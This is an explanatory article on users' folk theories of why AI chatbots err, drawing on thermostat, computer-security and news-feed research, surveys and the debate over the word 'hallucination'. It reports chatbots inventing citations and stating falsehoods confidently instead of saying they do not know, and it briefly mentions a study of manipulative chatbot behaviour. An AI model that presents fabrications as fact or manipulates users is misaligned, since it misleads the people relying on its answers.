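# Folk theories of why AI systems make mistakes, and the precautions they lead to

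## What is a folk theory, and how can one change what people do?

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT form their own explanations of why these systems make mistakes. Some think the chatbot could not find the answer, others that it learned from bad data or lied. Such an explanation is a folk theory, an informal account of how a system works that people use to predict what it will do and decide how to act. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word and then train further to act as an assistant. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated in a confident tone. Users who have encountered one usually want a way to avoid being fooled by another.

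Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a journal article on shift work and memory. The chatbot gives a complete, correctly formatted citation to an article in a real journal, but the article does not exist. The student concludes that the chatbot searched a large database of papers, found nothing on such a narrow subject and filled the gap. From then on, the student checks references on obscure subjects but accepts those on familiar subjects without checking. A classmate who gets the same false reference blames the wording of the request and starts adding "use only real, published articles" to every question.

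Each student has adopted a safeguard, meaning anything a user does to prevent, detect or limit the harm from an AI mistake. Both safeguards make sense given what the students believe. The students probably needed an abstention from the chatbot, a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". It gave them a false reference instead, and whether either student will catch the next one depends on how language models actually make mistakes.

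Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, explained both words in the term "folk theory". The theories are "folk" because a social group shares them and people acquire them from everyday experience or from one another. They are "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted them with the institutionalized theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments. The two can differ widely because, as Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) note in *ChatGPT in the public eye*, people build folk theories by generalizing from their own encounters with a system.

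Specialists have folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, regardless of who gives it, and observes that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. According to Lin, a phrase such as "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a specific argument and became a folk theory once people reused it as a general account of what large language models are.

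A related term is "mental model", a person's internal picture of a system, which may be partial or wrong. Some researchers treat a mental model as something like a blueprint and a folk theory as a looser set of guiding beliefs, but the two overlap a good deal. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, use a further distinction from earlier work on music recommendation. A person with a functional model knows how to use the system, while a person with a structural model also knows how it works inside. Somebody who has learned to paste a document into the chat before asking about it has a functional model, which becomes structural when they also know how the pasted text affects the AI's predictions.

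### The thermostat

Kempton chose the household thermostat because many people adjust one every day, though nobody has to study it at school, so they must be using some theory of how it works. Kempton found two theories in interviews in Michigan. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or a gas burner, and a higher setting makes the furnace put out more heat. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right and the valve theory wrong.

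The person who explained the valve theory most clearly was a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. If he was at home and felt cold, he said, he might turn it up high to get a lot of air out fast, then turn it down again. According to the feedback theory, this doesn't warm the house any faster, because the furnace runs at a constant rate and takes just as long to reach 68 degrees when the dial is set to 80. Bill also thought that he kept the temperature steady himself by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out, which gave him good reason to keep adjusting the dial.

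The valve theory was common. Of the 12 people in Kempton's focused interviews, two gave it in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat on full. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory, though he admits that this estimate rests on limited studies.

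To study behaviour, Kempton used data from automatic recorders that had logged hourly thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses over two years. In one house, the setting changed mainly in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when the household's routine changed. In another, somebody seems to have adjusted it at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake, over a range from 61 to 85 degrees Fahrenheit. Kempton attributed these frequent changes to the valve theory. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody had interviewed the families, and Kempton concedes that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. A later British field test, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, followed radiator settings in 47 flats for 12 months and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, so whatever theory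 those residents held was not visible in their settings.

The valve theory is quite a good guide to heating a house. Its holders turn the heat up in cold weather. A perfect feedback device should make this unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder, and the extra heat helps. When they come in from outside, they also heat the air above its normal temperature for a while. This makes them feel warm sooner, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature.

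The choice of theory affects heating bills most when people decide whether to turn the heat down at night. A valve theorist expects a lower setting to burn less fuel, and it does, though for a different reason. A cooler house leaks less heat through its walls and roof, so the furnace has less to replace over a full day. One woman told Kempton that her husband would argue that turning the thermostat down saved nothing, because the furnace would have to work so hard to reheat the house. He was reasoning from the feedback theory, which describes the thermostat better, but he reached the wrong conclusion because he had no theory of heat loss. Kempton worried that converting the public to the correct theory might do more harm than good, because people would lose their reason for turning the heat down at night.

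But valve theorists also spend effort on needless adjustments, and they waste fuel whenever they forget to turn the dial back down. They are also hard to persuade. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince a spouse that a higher setting does not heat the house faster. He attributes their failure to offering a single fact when they needed to replace an entire theory that already worked well enough.

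### Home computer security

A bad theory of heating wastes some money and leaves people less comfortable, but the stakes are higher when people have to judge a danger they cannot see. The standard study of this is *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010), which identified eight folk models among people who look after their own computers. Four were about viruses and other malicious software, and four were about the hackers who break in. People used these models to decide which security software to use and which expert advice to follow, and also to justify ignoring advice they had heard. For example, someone with a settled idea of what hackers are after can hear a recommendation, decide that it guards against something else, and ignore it.

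Wash's main example of the damage is the botnet, a network of home computers that an attacker has taken over and uses to attack other people. Botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in the folk models. For example, an owner who thinks viruses break the computers they infect might see no reason to clean a computer that still runs normally, even if an intruder is using it to attack strangers.

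Wash and Rader argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that even a "wrong" mental model sometimes leads to good security decisions. Having no firm belief may be worse than having a wrong one. In *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), Wash and Rader surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many reported only weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say that they took protective action. This is a correlation between self-reports, so it cannot show that a firmer belief would have made anyone act. But it gives reason to doubt that removing a mistaken theory is harmless in itself, since some people may be left with nothing to act on.

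Home heating and computer security differ in how easily people can see that their theory has failed. A householder can feel a cold room, and Kempton reports that people who can see a heating system operate choose the feedback theory on their own. The owner of an infected computer may not notice anything wrong. An invented reference is more like the infected computer, because it looks just like a real one until somebody searches for it.

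### Social media feeds

In the 2010s researchers studied folk theories of the software that decides which posts a person sees on Facebook and similar sites. Many users had no theory of this software because they did not know it existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to [Her]*, found that 62.5% of their 40 participants were unaware that an algorithm filtered the Facebook News Feed. A year later, in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories of the feed, also from interviews with 40 users. These users made plans based on their theories.

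The title comes from one such plan, which Quartz recounts in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*. A participant believed that interacting with a person brings more of that person's posts, and so would "like" a post and then hide it to avoid a flood of others. But most of the ten theories didn't suggest anything to do. The belief that Facebook picks posts at random, for example, explains the feed but doesn't suggest a way to change it. When the researchers set tasks that required changing the feed, participants drew on only two theories, the one about interaction and one that credited the site's own settings. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feed.

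For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about how they managed what others saw of them online. The researchers call a theory "good enough" if it helps its holder reach a goal, whether or not it is correct. One student noticed that Instagram search results seemed to depend on hashtags, concluded that hashtags drove everything, and reported more attention from the intended audience after using them. Another participant tagged friends freely, not knowing that friends of those friends would also see the posts, until one of them phoned to complain. The participant then tightened the privacy settings and tagged less.

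DeVito and colleagues coded 61% of these theories as malleable, meaning open to revision, and 29% as rigid. They could not judge the rest. People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform themselves, with little input from anyone else. Given these figures, Kempton's stubborn spouses seem less typical, although revising a sorted stack of cards in a laboratory is much easier than changing a habit at home.

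### From a belief to a result

The claim that a mistaken folk theory leaves people badly protected has four steps. A person believes something about what causes errors, the belief shapes when they expect errors, the expectation shapes which safeguard they choose, and the safeguard protects them well or badly. Any step can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | The student with the false reference | Evidence it needs |
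|---|---|---|
| Belief about the cause | The chatbot searches a store of papers and fills the gaps | Interviews for what people believe; surveys for how many believe it |
| Expectation of when errors occur | False references come up on obscure subjects | People's predictions about particular questions, before they see the answers |
| Choice of safeguard | The student looks up only the obscure references | Records of what people do, set beside what each of them believes |
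| Result | False references get into the essay, or they do not | A count of the errors that get through, with the safeguard and without it |

Interviews are the natural way to find out what people believe, but the questions can create the answer. In his interview with Kempton, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he "didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me", and that he had probably gone straight back to his old way of using the dial. A few dozen interviews also can't show how common a belief is. That takes something like the surveys in *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017), which collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people and then used further samples of about 1,500 each to group such metaphors into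 folk theories.

Expectations shift in a similar way. Kempton cites an unpublished study of 43 college students who imagined coming into a cold house and wanting it warm as fast as possible. Between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which comparable situations the researchers had asked about beforehand.

Interviews cannot establish what people go on to do. Bill believed that a high setting heated the house faster, but he felt that turning the dial up high was "sinful" and that he ought to choose the setting at which he would eventually be comfortable and bear the cold until the house warmed up. As Kempton notes, he therefore sometimes worked the thermostat just as a believer in the feedback theory would. Had Kempton known only Bill's theory, he would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Researchers need to study what the same people say and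 do, as Forget, Pearman and colleagues (2016) did for computer security by combining interviews with data from participants' home computers. Even when belief and behaviour match, the belief may not have caused the behaviour. A person may skip a tedious precaution first and find a theory to excuse it afterwards. To show that the belief came first, researchers have to change it in one group, leave it alone in a comparable group, and watch what both do.

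Interviews reveal even less about the result, because people cannot report an error they never noticed. The student who checks only obscure references will keep thinking the method works until someone discovers the false references on familiar subjects. The Instagram user's hashtags present a milder form of the same problem. Attention rose after the user changed tactics, but nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. To measure a result, a researcher needs a comparison group and errors whose number and location the researcher knows in advance.

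Rismani and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants, so that the researchers could supply most of the mental model, and randomly assigned them to one of two videos. One video covered how to use an assistant, and the other also explained how it works. Everyone then wrote a timed cover letter with the help of an assistant. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in its suggestions, so they could see which flawed suggestions each person accepted and count the errors left in the finished letter. The people who had learned how the assistant works left more errors in their letters.

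## How do users explain AI mistakes?

Unlike the participants in Rismani and colleagues' experiment, who learned about the system from a video, most users have to work out for themselves how AI works. National surveys give a rough idea of what they conclude. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the survey's public dataset, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The rest thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%) or that a person in the background writes each answer (6%).

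People who believe in the database accept most of the lookup theory, which holds that a chatbot retrieves stored answers and errs when it cannot find one. The survey doesn't show how many accept all of it, because the question did not mention mistakes. Respondents had to pick one of four options, and the shares add up to 100%, so apparently nobody could answer "I don't know". Random guessing would have given each option about 25%. The 28% for next-word prediction is so close to this that many of those people may have been guessing. The 45% for the database is too high to explain by guessing.

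Regular users did no better than anyone else. Among them, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database. A fluent paragraph looks much the same whether a program found it or composed it, so frequent use may do little to correct the belief. Only 39% of respondents knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing. Another 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions, which would give them a reason to think that the chatbot looks its answers up.

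The survey also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half of the respondents (51%) knew, but 21% thought that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. People can know that AI makes things up without knowing the word for it, so the analysis goes too far in concluding that half the public does not know this. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly newer survey of 2,519 US adults, from October 2025. Only 40% said they knew what it means to say that AI is hallucinating, but 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

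| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| An AI with internet access never makes things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

Few Americans think that a good prompt or an internet connection makes a chatbot infallible. But these statements contain words like "always" and "never", so people who reject them may still believe that a good prompt prevents most errors. Many respondents also took no side, so their beliefs may be weakly held, like many of the beliefs about viruses and hackers that Wash and Rader found.

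In surveys, 45% of Americans think chatbots look up answers, but only 9% think that internet access stops them from inventing things. These findings are compatible, because someone can believe that a chatbot looks answers up and also that it invents one when it finds nothing, like the student who blamed a false reference on a gap in the database. Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody can check how individuals combine these beliefs.

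### What computer engineering students said

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students about hallucinations by large language models (LLMs). The students answered three questions in an online course questionnaire in the autumn of 2025, using their own words rather than choosing from prewritten answers. They described hallucinations they had seen, said how they identify them, and answered the question "Do you know why LLMs hallucinate?" One researcher labelled each meaningful passage with a code such as "fabricated citations", the other checked the labels, and together they grouped the codes into themes. The researchers agreed on about 93% of the codes for the students' explanations and settled the rest by discussion.

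Fifty-two students offered an explanation, though nine said they were unsure. Most pointed to the way the system produces text. Over 40% of the comments on this theme mentioned statistical prediction of the next word. Others said the system cannot check facts, or that it has to produce something whatever the question. "I've never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer," one student wrote, and concluded that it answers "just for the sake of giving me an answer". A few comments explicitly rejected the idea that the system looks up its responses in a database.

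Twenty comments expressed the bad-data theory, the belief that errors come from gaps, falsehoods or bias in the training data. Half of these were about gaps. One student assumed that the subject "is not in its training data or out of its expertise". Others thought the data contained errors, including a student who reasoned that people keep repeating the wrong thing until ChatGPT starts "to believe the wrong and share it". Only two mentioned bias.

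Several students held the bad-prompt theory, that errors come from how the user worded the request. They blamed ambiguous, incomplete or badly structured prompts, and one thought that a long conversation could affect the model's "memory retention". People outside engineering give this explanation too. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, participants attributed a factual error to human error, such as unclear input, in about 12% of their reactions.

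Some explanations clearly described other kinds of software. One student wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data", which is almost exactly the lookup theory. Another wrote that a chatbot is an algorithm and that "these codes may have some errors". This is the glitch theory, the belief that errors are ordinary software bugs that a repair will remove. Someone who holds it might reasonably wait for the next version, and a few students said that newer models hallucinate less.

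Shoufan and Esmaeil sort these explanations into four mental models. In the search-engine model, the AI retrieves stored information and fabricates something when it finds none. In the inductive pattern detection model, it picks likely words from statistical patterns, so its sentences can be fluent but false. Students with the ungrounded cognition model also say that the system doesn't understand what it is saying, so it can't recognise when it is wrong. The prompt-constraint model traces errors to requests that leave out necessary context, so the AI has to make assumptions.

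It is unclear how many students hold each model. Shoufan and Esmaeil write in their abstract that many students described a search engine with a database, but they give no count, and their results mention only "several" comments with misconceptions of any kind. They suggest that the search-engine model may explain why students so often blamed the training data, though a student who thinks in terms of prediction can just as easily blame gaps in the data. One student gave an explanation that doesn't require a database, writing that language models learn from huge amounts of text and, when they lack data on a topic, "try to fill in the gaps by guessing".

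The students' answers may also overstate how well they understand AI while they are using it. They answered under their own names in an academic setting and were free to consult other sources, including an AI. One began an explanation with "upon doing some research". Bill, the man with the thermostat, produced a better theory under questioning and then went back to his old one. Likewise, a student who can write a correct paragraph about statistical prediction may treat the chatbot as a reference library an hour later. The students were also all engineers close to graduation at one institution, so their knowledge of prediction is weak evidence of what other users would write.

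### How the students say they spot errors

When asked how they identify hallucinations, 54 of the students described at least one method and two admitted that they could not. Of the 96 usable comments, 54% described judging the answer while reading it. Nearly half of those were about answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Other students distrusted answers that were too long, too general or beside the point, or that came without sources. One student said a warning sign was "over explaining something simple, using big words to make it seem intelligent".

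The other 46% of comments described some kind of verification. Of these, 70% (roughly 31 comments) involved a source outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a textbook, the student's own notes or a test run of the code. In the remaining 30% (roughly 13 comments), students used the same model. They asked the question again and compared the answers, told the model to elaborate, asked where its information came from, or asked how confident it was.

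Some of these habits follow from a theory. One student wrote that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge". The student therefore asks twice, expecting the model to repeat its answer if it has learned the fact. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test how well any of the students' methods worked.

Students complained that wrong answers can be convincing, yet many of them rely on noticing that an answer doesn't sound right, a contradiction that Shoufan and Esmaeil point out. It may be smaller than it looks. Shoufan and Esmaeil write that a majority of students rely on intuition, but their percentages count comments, and one student could make several. A student who reads suspiciously and then checks the textbook could be counted under both methods. The study also reports explanations and detection methods separately, so it doesn't show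 whether students with the lookup theory check their answers any differently from students who talk about prediction.

### Lying and blame

Some users accuse the chatbot of dishonesty, at least in their choice of words, though none of the engineering students quoted so far did. The intent theory is the belief that the system knows the truth and lies, hides it or acts on a will of its own. An example is the title of a study of app reviews by Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), *My AI is Lying to Me*.

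The researchers started with 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, posted between 2022 and 2024. Keyword filters reduced these to about 20,000, a scoring program ranked them, and two researchers read the top 1,000. They confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations, defined broadly to include gibberish and malformed pictures. Wrong facts made up 38% of these reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25% and invented information 15%. The study's headline figure of 1.75% is the 350 confirmed reports divided by the 20,000 reviews that passed the keyword filters, most of which the researchers did not read. Of the 1,000 they read, 35% were confirmed reports. Neither figure measures how often users run into hallucinations.

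The reviews also don't establish that many people think their AI lies. The phrase "made up" appeared 70 times in the confirmed reports, and "lie" was among the top words in a cluster of complaints about invented information. But the filters had searched for "made up" and "bot is lying", so such wording was bound to be common in the reviews they selected. The paper's title is the researchers' paraphrase of the reviewers' mood. A person who writes in a one-star review that an app lied may simply be angry with it.

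When interviewers ask directly, most people say that the AI did not lie to them. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied output that misleads people without any intention behind it. The researchers surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who reported having received deceptive responses, then interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and does not deceive on purpose. "It hasn't lied to me," said an engineer at a robotics company. "I take it as incompetence." The researchers asked about deception, which could have encouraged the opposite answer, so this result deserves some weight despite the small sample.

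Only six of the 12 interviewees offered an explanation other than lying. The others found the errors strange but did not know what caused them. Three of the six thought that ChatGPT tries to give an answer that sounds right, whatever the request. The robotics engineer suspected that it misinterprets certain words in the prompt, and a student wondered whether the training data was wrong. All 12 used ChatGPT in daily life and nine used it at work, so people can evidently use it for a long time without a theory of why it makes mistakes.

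Users can also blame a chatbot without thinking that it lied. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 50% of users held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading output, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible and 10% blamed users. The only interviewee who held ChatGPT alone responsible said that he dealt directly with it and had not considered anyone else's involvement. A larger share, 65%, agreed in the survey by Eom and colleagues that generative AI systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, perhaps because the statement did not include the developers as an alternative.

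In the same survey, only 26% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems can distinguish what is true from what is false. A liar has to know the truth, so if people are consistent, not many more than 26% can believe that a chatbot knowingly deceives them. People could believe that a chatbot acts on a will of its own without thinking it knows the truth, but 42% agreed that these systems can only do what humans tell them to do, which conflicts with that belief.

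That second form of the intent theory is easier to find when the output is bizarre. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues, 2025), 20 people used an early version, ChatGPT 3.5, and saw it give meaningless replies to their requests. Participants with a background in computer science or long experience with language models saw the replies as errors, while novices saw them as the model's autonomous behaviour. The chatbot had seemed soothing and polite, but now it struck people as an unfamiliar "alien" or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

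People attribute minds to image generators too. Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about the output of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Participants attributed a variety of "mental states" to the program. A picture usually makes no claim about the world, so a perceived wish to deceive is unlikely to be the only reason people think of a program as having a mind.

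In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, some participants gave human-like reasons for what the system did even though they acknowledged that it works by statistics. Their explanations influenced whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. A survey that allows one answer per person would miss such mixtures. Sorting users into lookup theorists and intent theorists would miss them too, since one person may explain different mistakes with different theories.

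### Where the theories come from

The lookup theory most likely comes from search engines. Users type a question into a chatbot and get an answer, as people have done with Google for more than two decades, so it is natural to assume that the two work the same way. Work and searching for information are the most common uses of chatbots, and about four in ten US adults now use them to search, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Many of the interviewees in the study by Zhan and colleagues compared ChatGPT with search engines, and one said he had "gone back to Google after an initial enthusiasm".

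A chat window, unlike a search box, invites users to judge AI answers as they would a person's. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* argues that conversation makes AI easier to use because people already have routines for asking questions and judging the answers. They learned those routines from dealing with other people. Someone who answers a question fluently and in detail usually knows something about the subject, and if the answer turns out to be false, we wonder whether they were mistaken or lying. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 3% named search engines. But the argument that chat shapes users' beliefs about AI still rests on its resemblance to human conversation. To show that the interface produces those beliefs, researchers would have to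 give comparable groups the same model behind different interfaces and ask how they think it works.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople for *Into the black box* and found that participants inferred how chatbots work by using them and comparing them with familiar objects. The participants' theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect from it, and they shaped how participants dealt with it. In the interviews about Stable Diffusion, participants formed some theories from particular pictures, but others began as general ideas that they then applied to the pictures in front of them.

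But users can learn only from the errors they notice. Nearly a quarter of the engineering students' comments about errors concerned false or nonexistent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that such errors stand out because anyone can look up a reference, while spotting a subtle flaw in reasoning takes expertise. A user who looks up references only on obscure subjects will find false ones only there, and each one will seem to confirm that obscurity causes errors.

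Technical vocabulary is another, unreliable source of these theories. Li and colleagues found that laypeople build theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning". One of the engineering students did something similar with "token", the word for the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and claimed that hallucinations happen "when tokens get very large". The fifth of Americans who thought that a hallucinating AI "creates images in its mind" were giving "hallucinating" its everyday meaning.

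Users also draw on other people's successes and failures to explain AI mistakes. A chef whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed knew that friends used ChatGPT for advanced tasks, and concluded that there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and that her own lack of knowledge was holding her back. She reached this explanation, which is close to the bad-prompt theory, by comparing herself with her friends, without any information about how the system works. Three other interviewees said that the media, family or friends had affected how much they trusted ChatGPT.

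What people hear about AI can change their beliefs about it, even when they have not used it in the meantime. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) tested three messages common in public discussion of language models. People who watched a short video presenting the models as companions credited them with more mental capacities. Because the researchers chose what people saw, the message can be considered a cause of this belief.

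## How do the press and commentators explain AI mistakes?

In January 2023, The New York Times warned that a chatbot might tell readers that Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and explained that AI researchers call such untruths "hallucination". Someone who wrote to Grammarphobia (2023), a blog about English usage, objected to the word: "To me, the chatbot is lying, not hallucinating." The two words imply different causes. A liar knows the truth and hides it, while a person who hallucinates is sincerely mistaken because of faulty perception. Neither word is a good description of a program that predicts words, but computer scientists had reasons for choosing "hallucination" and did not always mean it as a criticism.

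### From fingerprints to chatbots

Pearson shows in *Why "Hallucination"?* (2024) that computer scientists coined the term more than once. In 1982 John Tait used it for a fault in FRUMP, an early program for analysing text. FRUMP sometimes found what it expected in a text, whatever the text said. Tait's main complaint was that it did this "without leaving any indication that it has had difficulty". He thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

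Researchers who worked on images used the word "hallucination" more favourably. In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness used it to describe how a network turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a first step towards cleaning up real fingerprints. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for a program that enlarged blurry pictures of faces by adding pixels the original lacked. Both programs were meant to invent detail. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* describes hallucination in this period as more of a research opportunity than a hindrance.

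The word "hallucination" acquired its present meaning gradually. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote about models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Two years later, machine translation researchers were complaining about fluent output that had nothing to do with the original text. For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched 14 databases and found 333 publications that defined the term for language models. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Definitions since then vary, and some contradict each other.

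Pearson argues that the modern use of "hallucinate" makes errors look like exceptions, as if a chatbot normally perceives the world correctly and occasionally lapses. Baker and Kanade's use didn't imply this, because their program "hallucinated" the added pixels in every picture, whether or not they matched the real face. Pearson would like the public to think of chatbots in the same way. This describes the process better, since a chatbot composes true and false sentences by the same method. But it doesn't explain why some questions produce many more false sentences than others, which a user deciding what to check would most like to know.

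Some critics suspect that the industry chose the flattering word "hallucination" to disguise a defect. Pearson shared this suspicion until reading the early papers, whose authors were not selling chatbots. Companies may still have a reason to keep the word. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that the term could lead to "incorrect mental models of how the model learns", but used it anyway.

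### Confabulation, bullshit or just a mistake?

According to Maleki and colleagues' summary, Østergaard and Nielbo object to the word "hallucination" on psychiatric grounds, because AI has no senses and so cannot perceive something that isn't there, and because the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by associating their illness with a technical failing. Other critics worry more about what the public will believe. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* calls the word a "lazy and dangerously misleading metaphor" that hides what is happening, and CounterPunch's *When Algorithms Break the News* (2025) objects that it makes chatbots sound human.

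In 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" in the technology magazine Ars Technica as a term for ChatGPT's mistakes. A person confabulates when the brain fills a gap in memory convincingly, without intent to deceive. Edwards wrote that ChatGPT similarly fills gaps in its data with plausible words. The term suggests neither faulty eyesight nor lying. But it is very close to the theory of the student with the false reference, and it could likewise discourage readers from checking answers on familiar subjects.

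Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which isn't. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its output looks like an attempt to state facts but is produced without any concern for whether it is true.

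Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three metaphors. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps people understand something unfamiliar by matching it to something they already know. Pantsar and Fabry say this works only if the two things are similar enough, their parts can be matched in a workable way, and the familiar thing is itself clear. They argue that "hallucination" fails all three conditions. Chatbots have no conscious experience, as far as anyone can tell. Hallucinations occur in perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, which psychologists class as a kind of action. And scientists who study hallucinations disagree about how to define them.

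"Confabulation" has the same problem with definitions. Edwards avoids it by restricting the word to false memories, but those are memories of a personal past, which a chatbot doesn't have. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft "bullshit" requires a speaker with an agenda. Hard bullshit requires a real intention to mislead, and a program doesn't have intentions just because people can describe it as if it did.

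The objection to soft bullshit is the weakest of these. Hicks and colleagues could drop the agenda and keep their main point, that nothing in the program distinguishes reporting a fact from making one up. A more serious difficulty is that, by Pantsar and Fabry's own account, developers adjust the model with human feedback after the first stage of training, partly to make its answers more accurate. "Indifferent to truth" therefore describes the first stage better than it describes the product people use.

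Pantsar and Fabry recommend plain words such as "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong". They also distinguish a chatbot's mistakes from bugs. A bug makes software run differently from how its programmers intended, but a chatbot can give a false answer while its software runs as intended. This counts against the glitch theory, since a programmer looking for a faulty line of code probably won't find one.

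Pantsar and Fabry anticipate two defences of the familiar terms. The first is that this is only a matter of words, and a metaphor that helps some people does no harm. They reply that some readers may not realise it is a metaphor. The Americans who took the word literally in the Searchlight Institute's survey are some evidence for this. The second defence is that journalists use "hallucination" in its everyday sense, so it need not satisfy psychiatrists. Pantsar and Fabry reply that everyday meanings also vary from person to person, and cite research showing that people disagree about what counts as pain or lying. This objection seems too strict, because most people can still talk about pain and lying despite those disagreements.

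A better defence of the word "hallucination" is that "mistake" is too broad. A wrong sum, an outdated price and an invented court case are all mistakes, but people may need to guard against them in different ways. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) keeps "hallucination" as the name for false content that a system generates without beliefs or any intent to deceive. Fact-checkers and misinformation researchers usually look for a person behind a falsehood, and Shao wants a term for cases without one.

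### What researchers have counted in the news

Journalists often describe chatbots as acting on their own, but seldom as thinking. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) covers 18,032 articles that 15 English-language outlets published from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% described it as having a mind, and the researchers found none that credited it with feelings. Some critics also used human terms, calling chatbots "bullshitters", so such terms were not always a sign of credulity. These figures cover news about language models in general, so articles about their errors could be quite different.

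Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI as We Describe It*, collected 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 about language models in health. Of the 2,254 news articles, 78.9% mentioned risks to the quality of information, a category that includes fabricated citations and wrong answers but also bias and deepfakes. Fewer than 3% explained that language models generate text from probabilities instead of retrieving it.

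| Source of the items | Share that explained how language models generate text |
|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 31.0% |
| News articles | under 3% |
| Research press releases | under 3% |
| Reddit posts | 1.1% |
| TikTok videos | 0.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did the coding, and the researchers checked its work against human judgments of only 100 items. But even if it missed half of the explanations, they would appear in fewer than 6% of the news articles. Readers of health news have seen many warnings about chatbots but very little explanation of why those warnings are needed. Yadlin (2024), who studied journalists' stories about chatbots and hallucinations, also sees a blind spot in how journalists inform citizens about technology.

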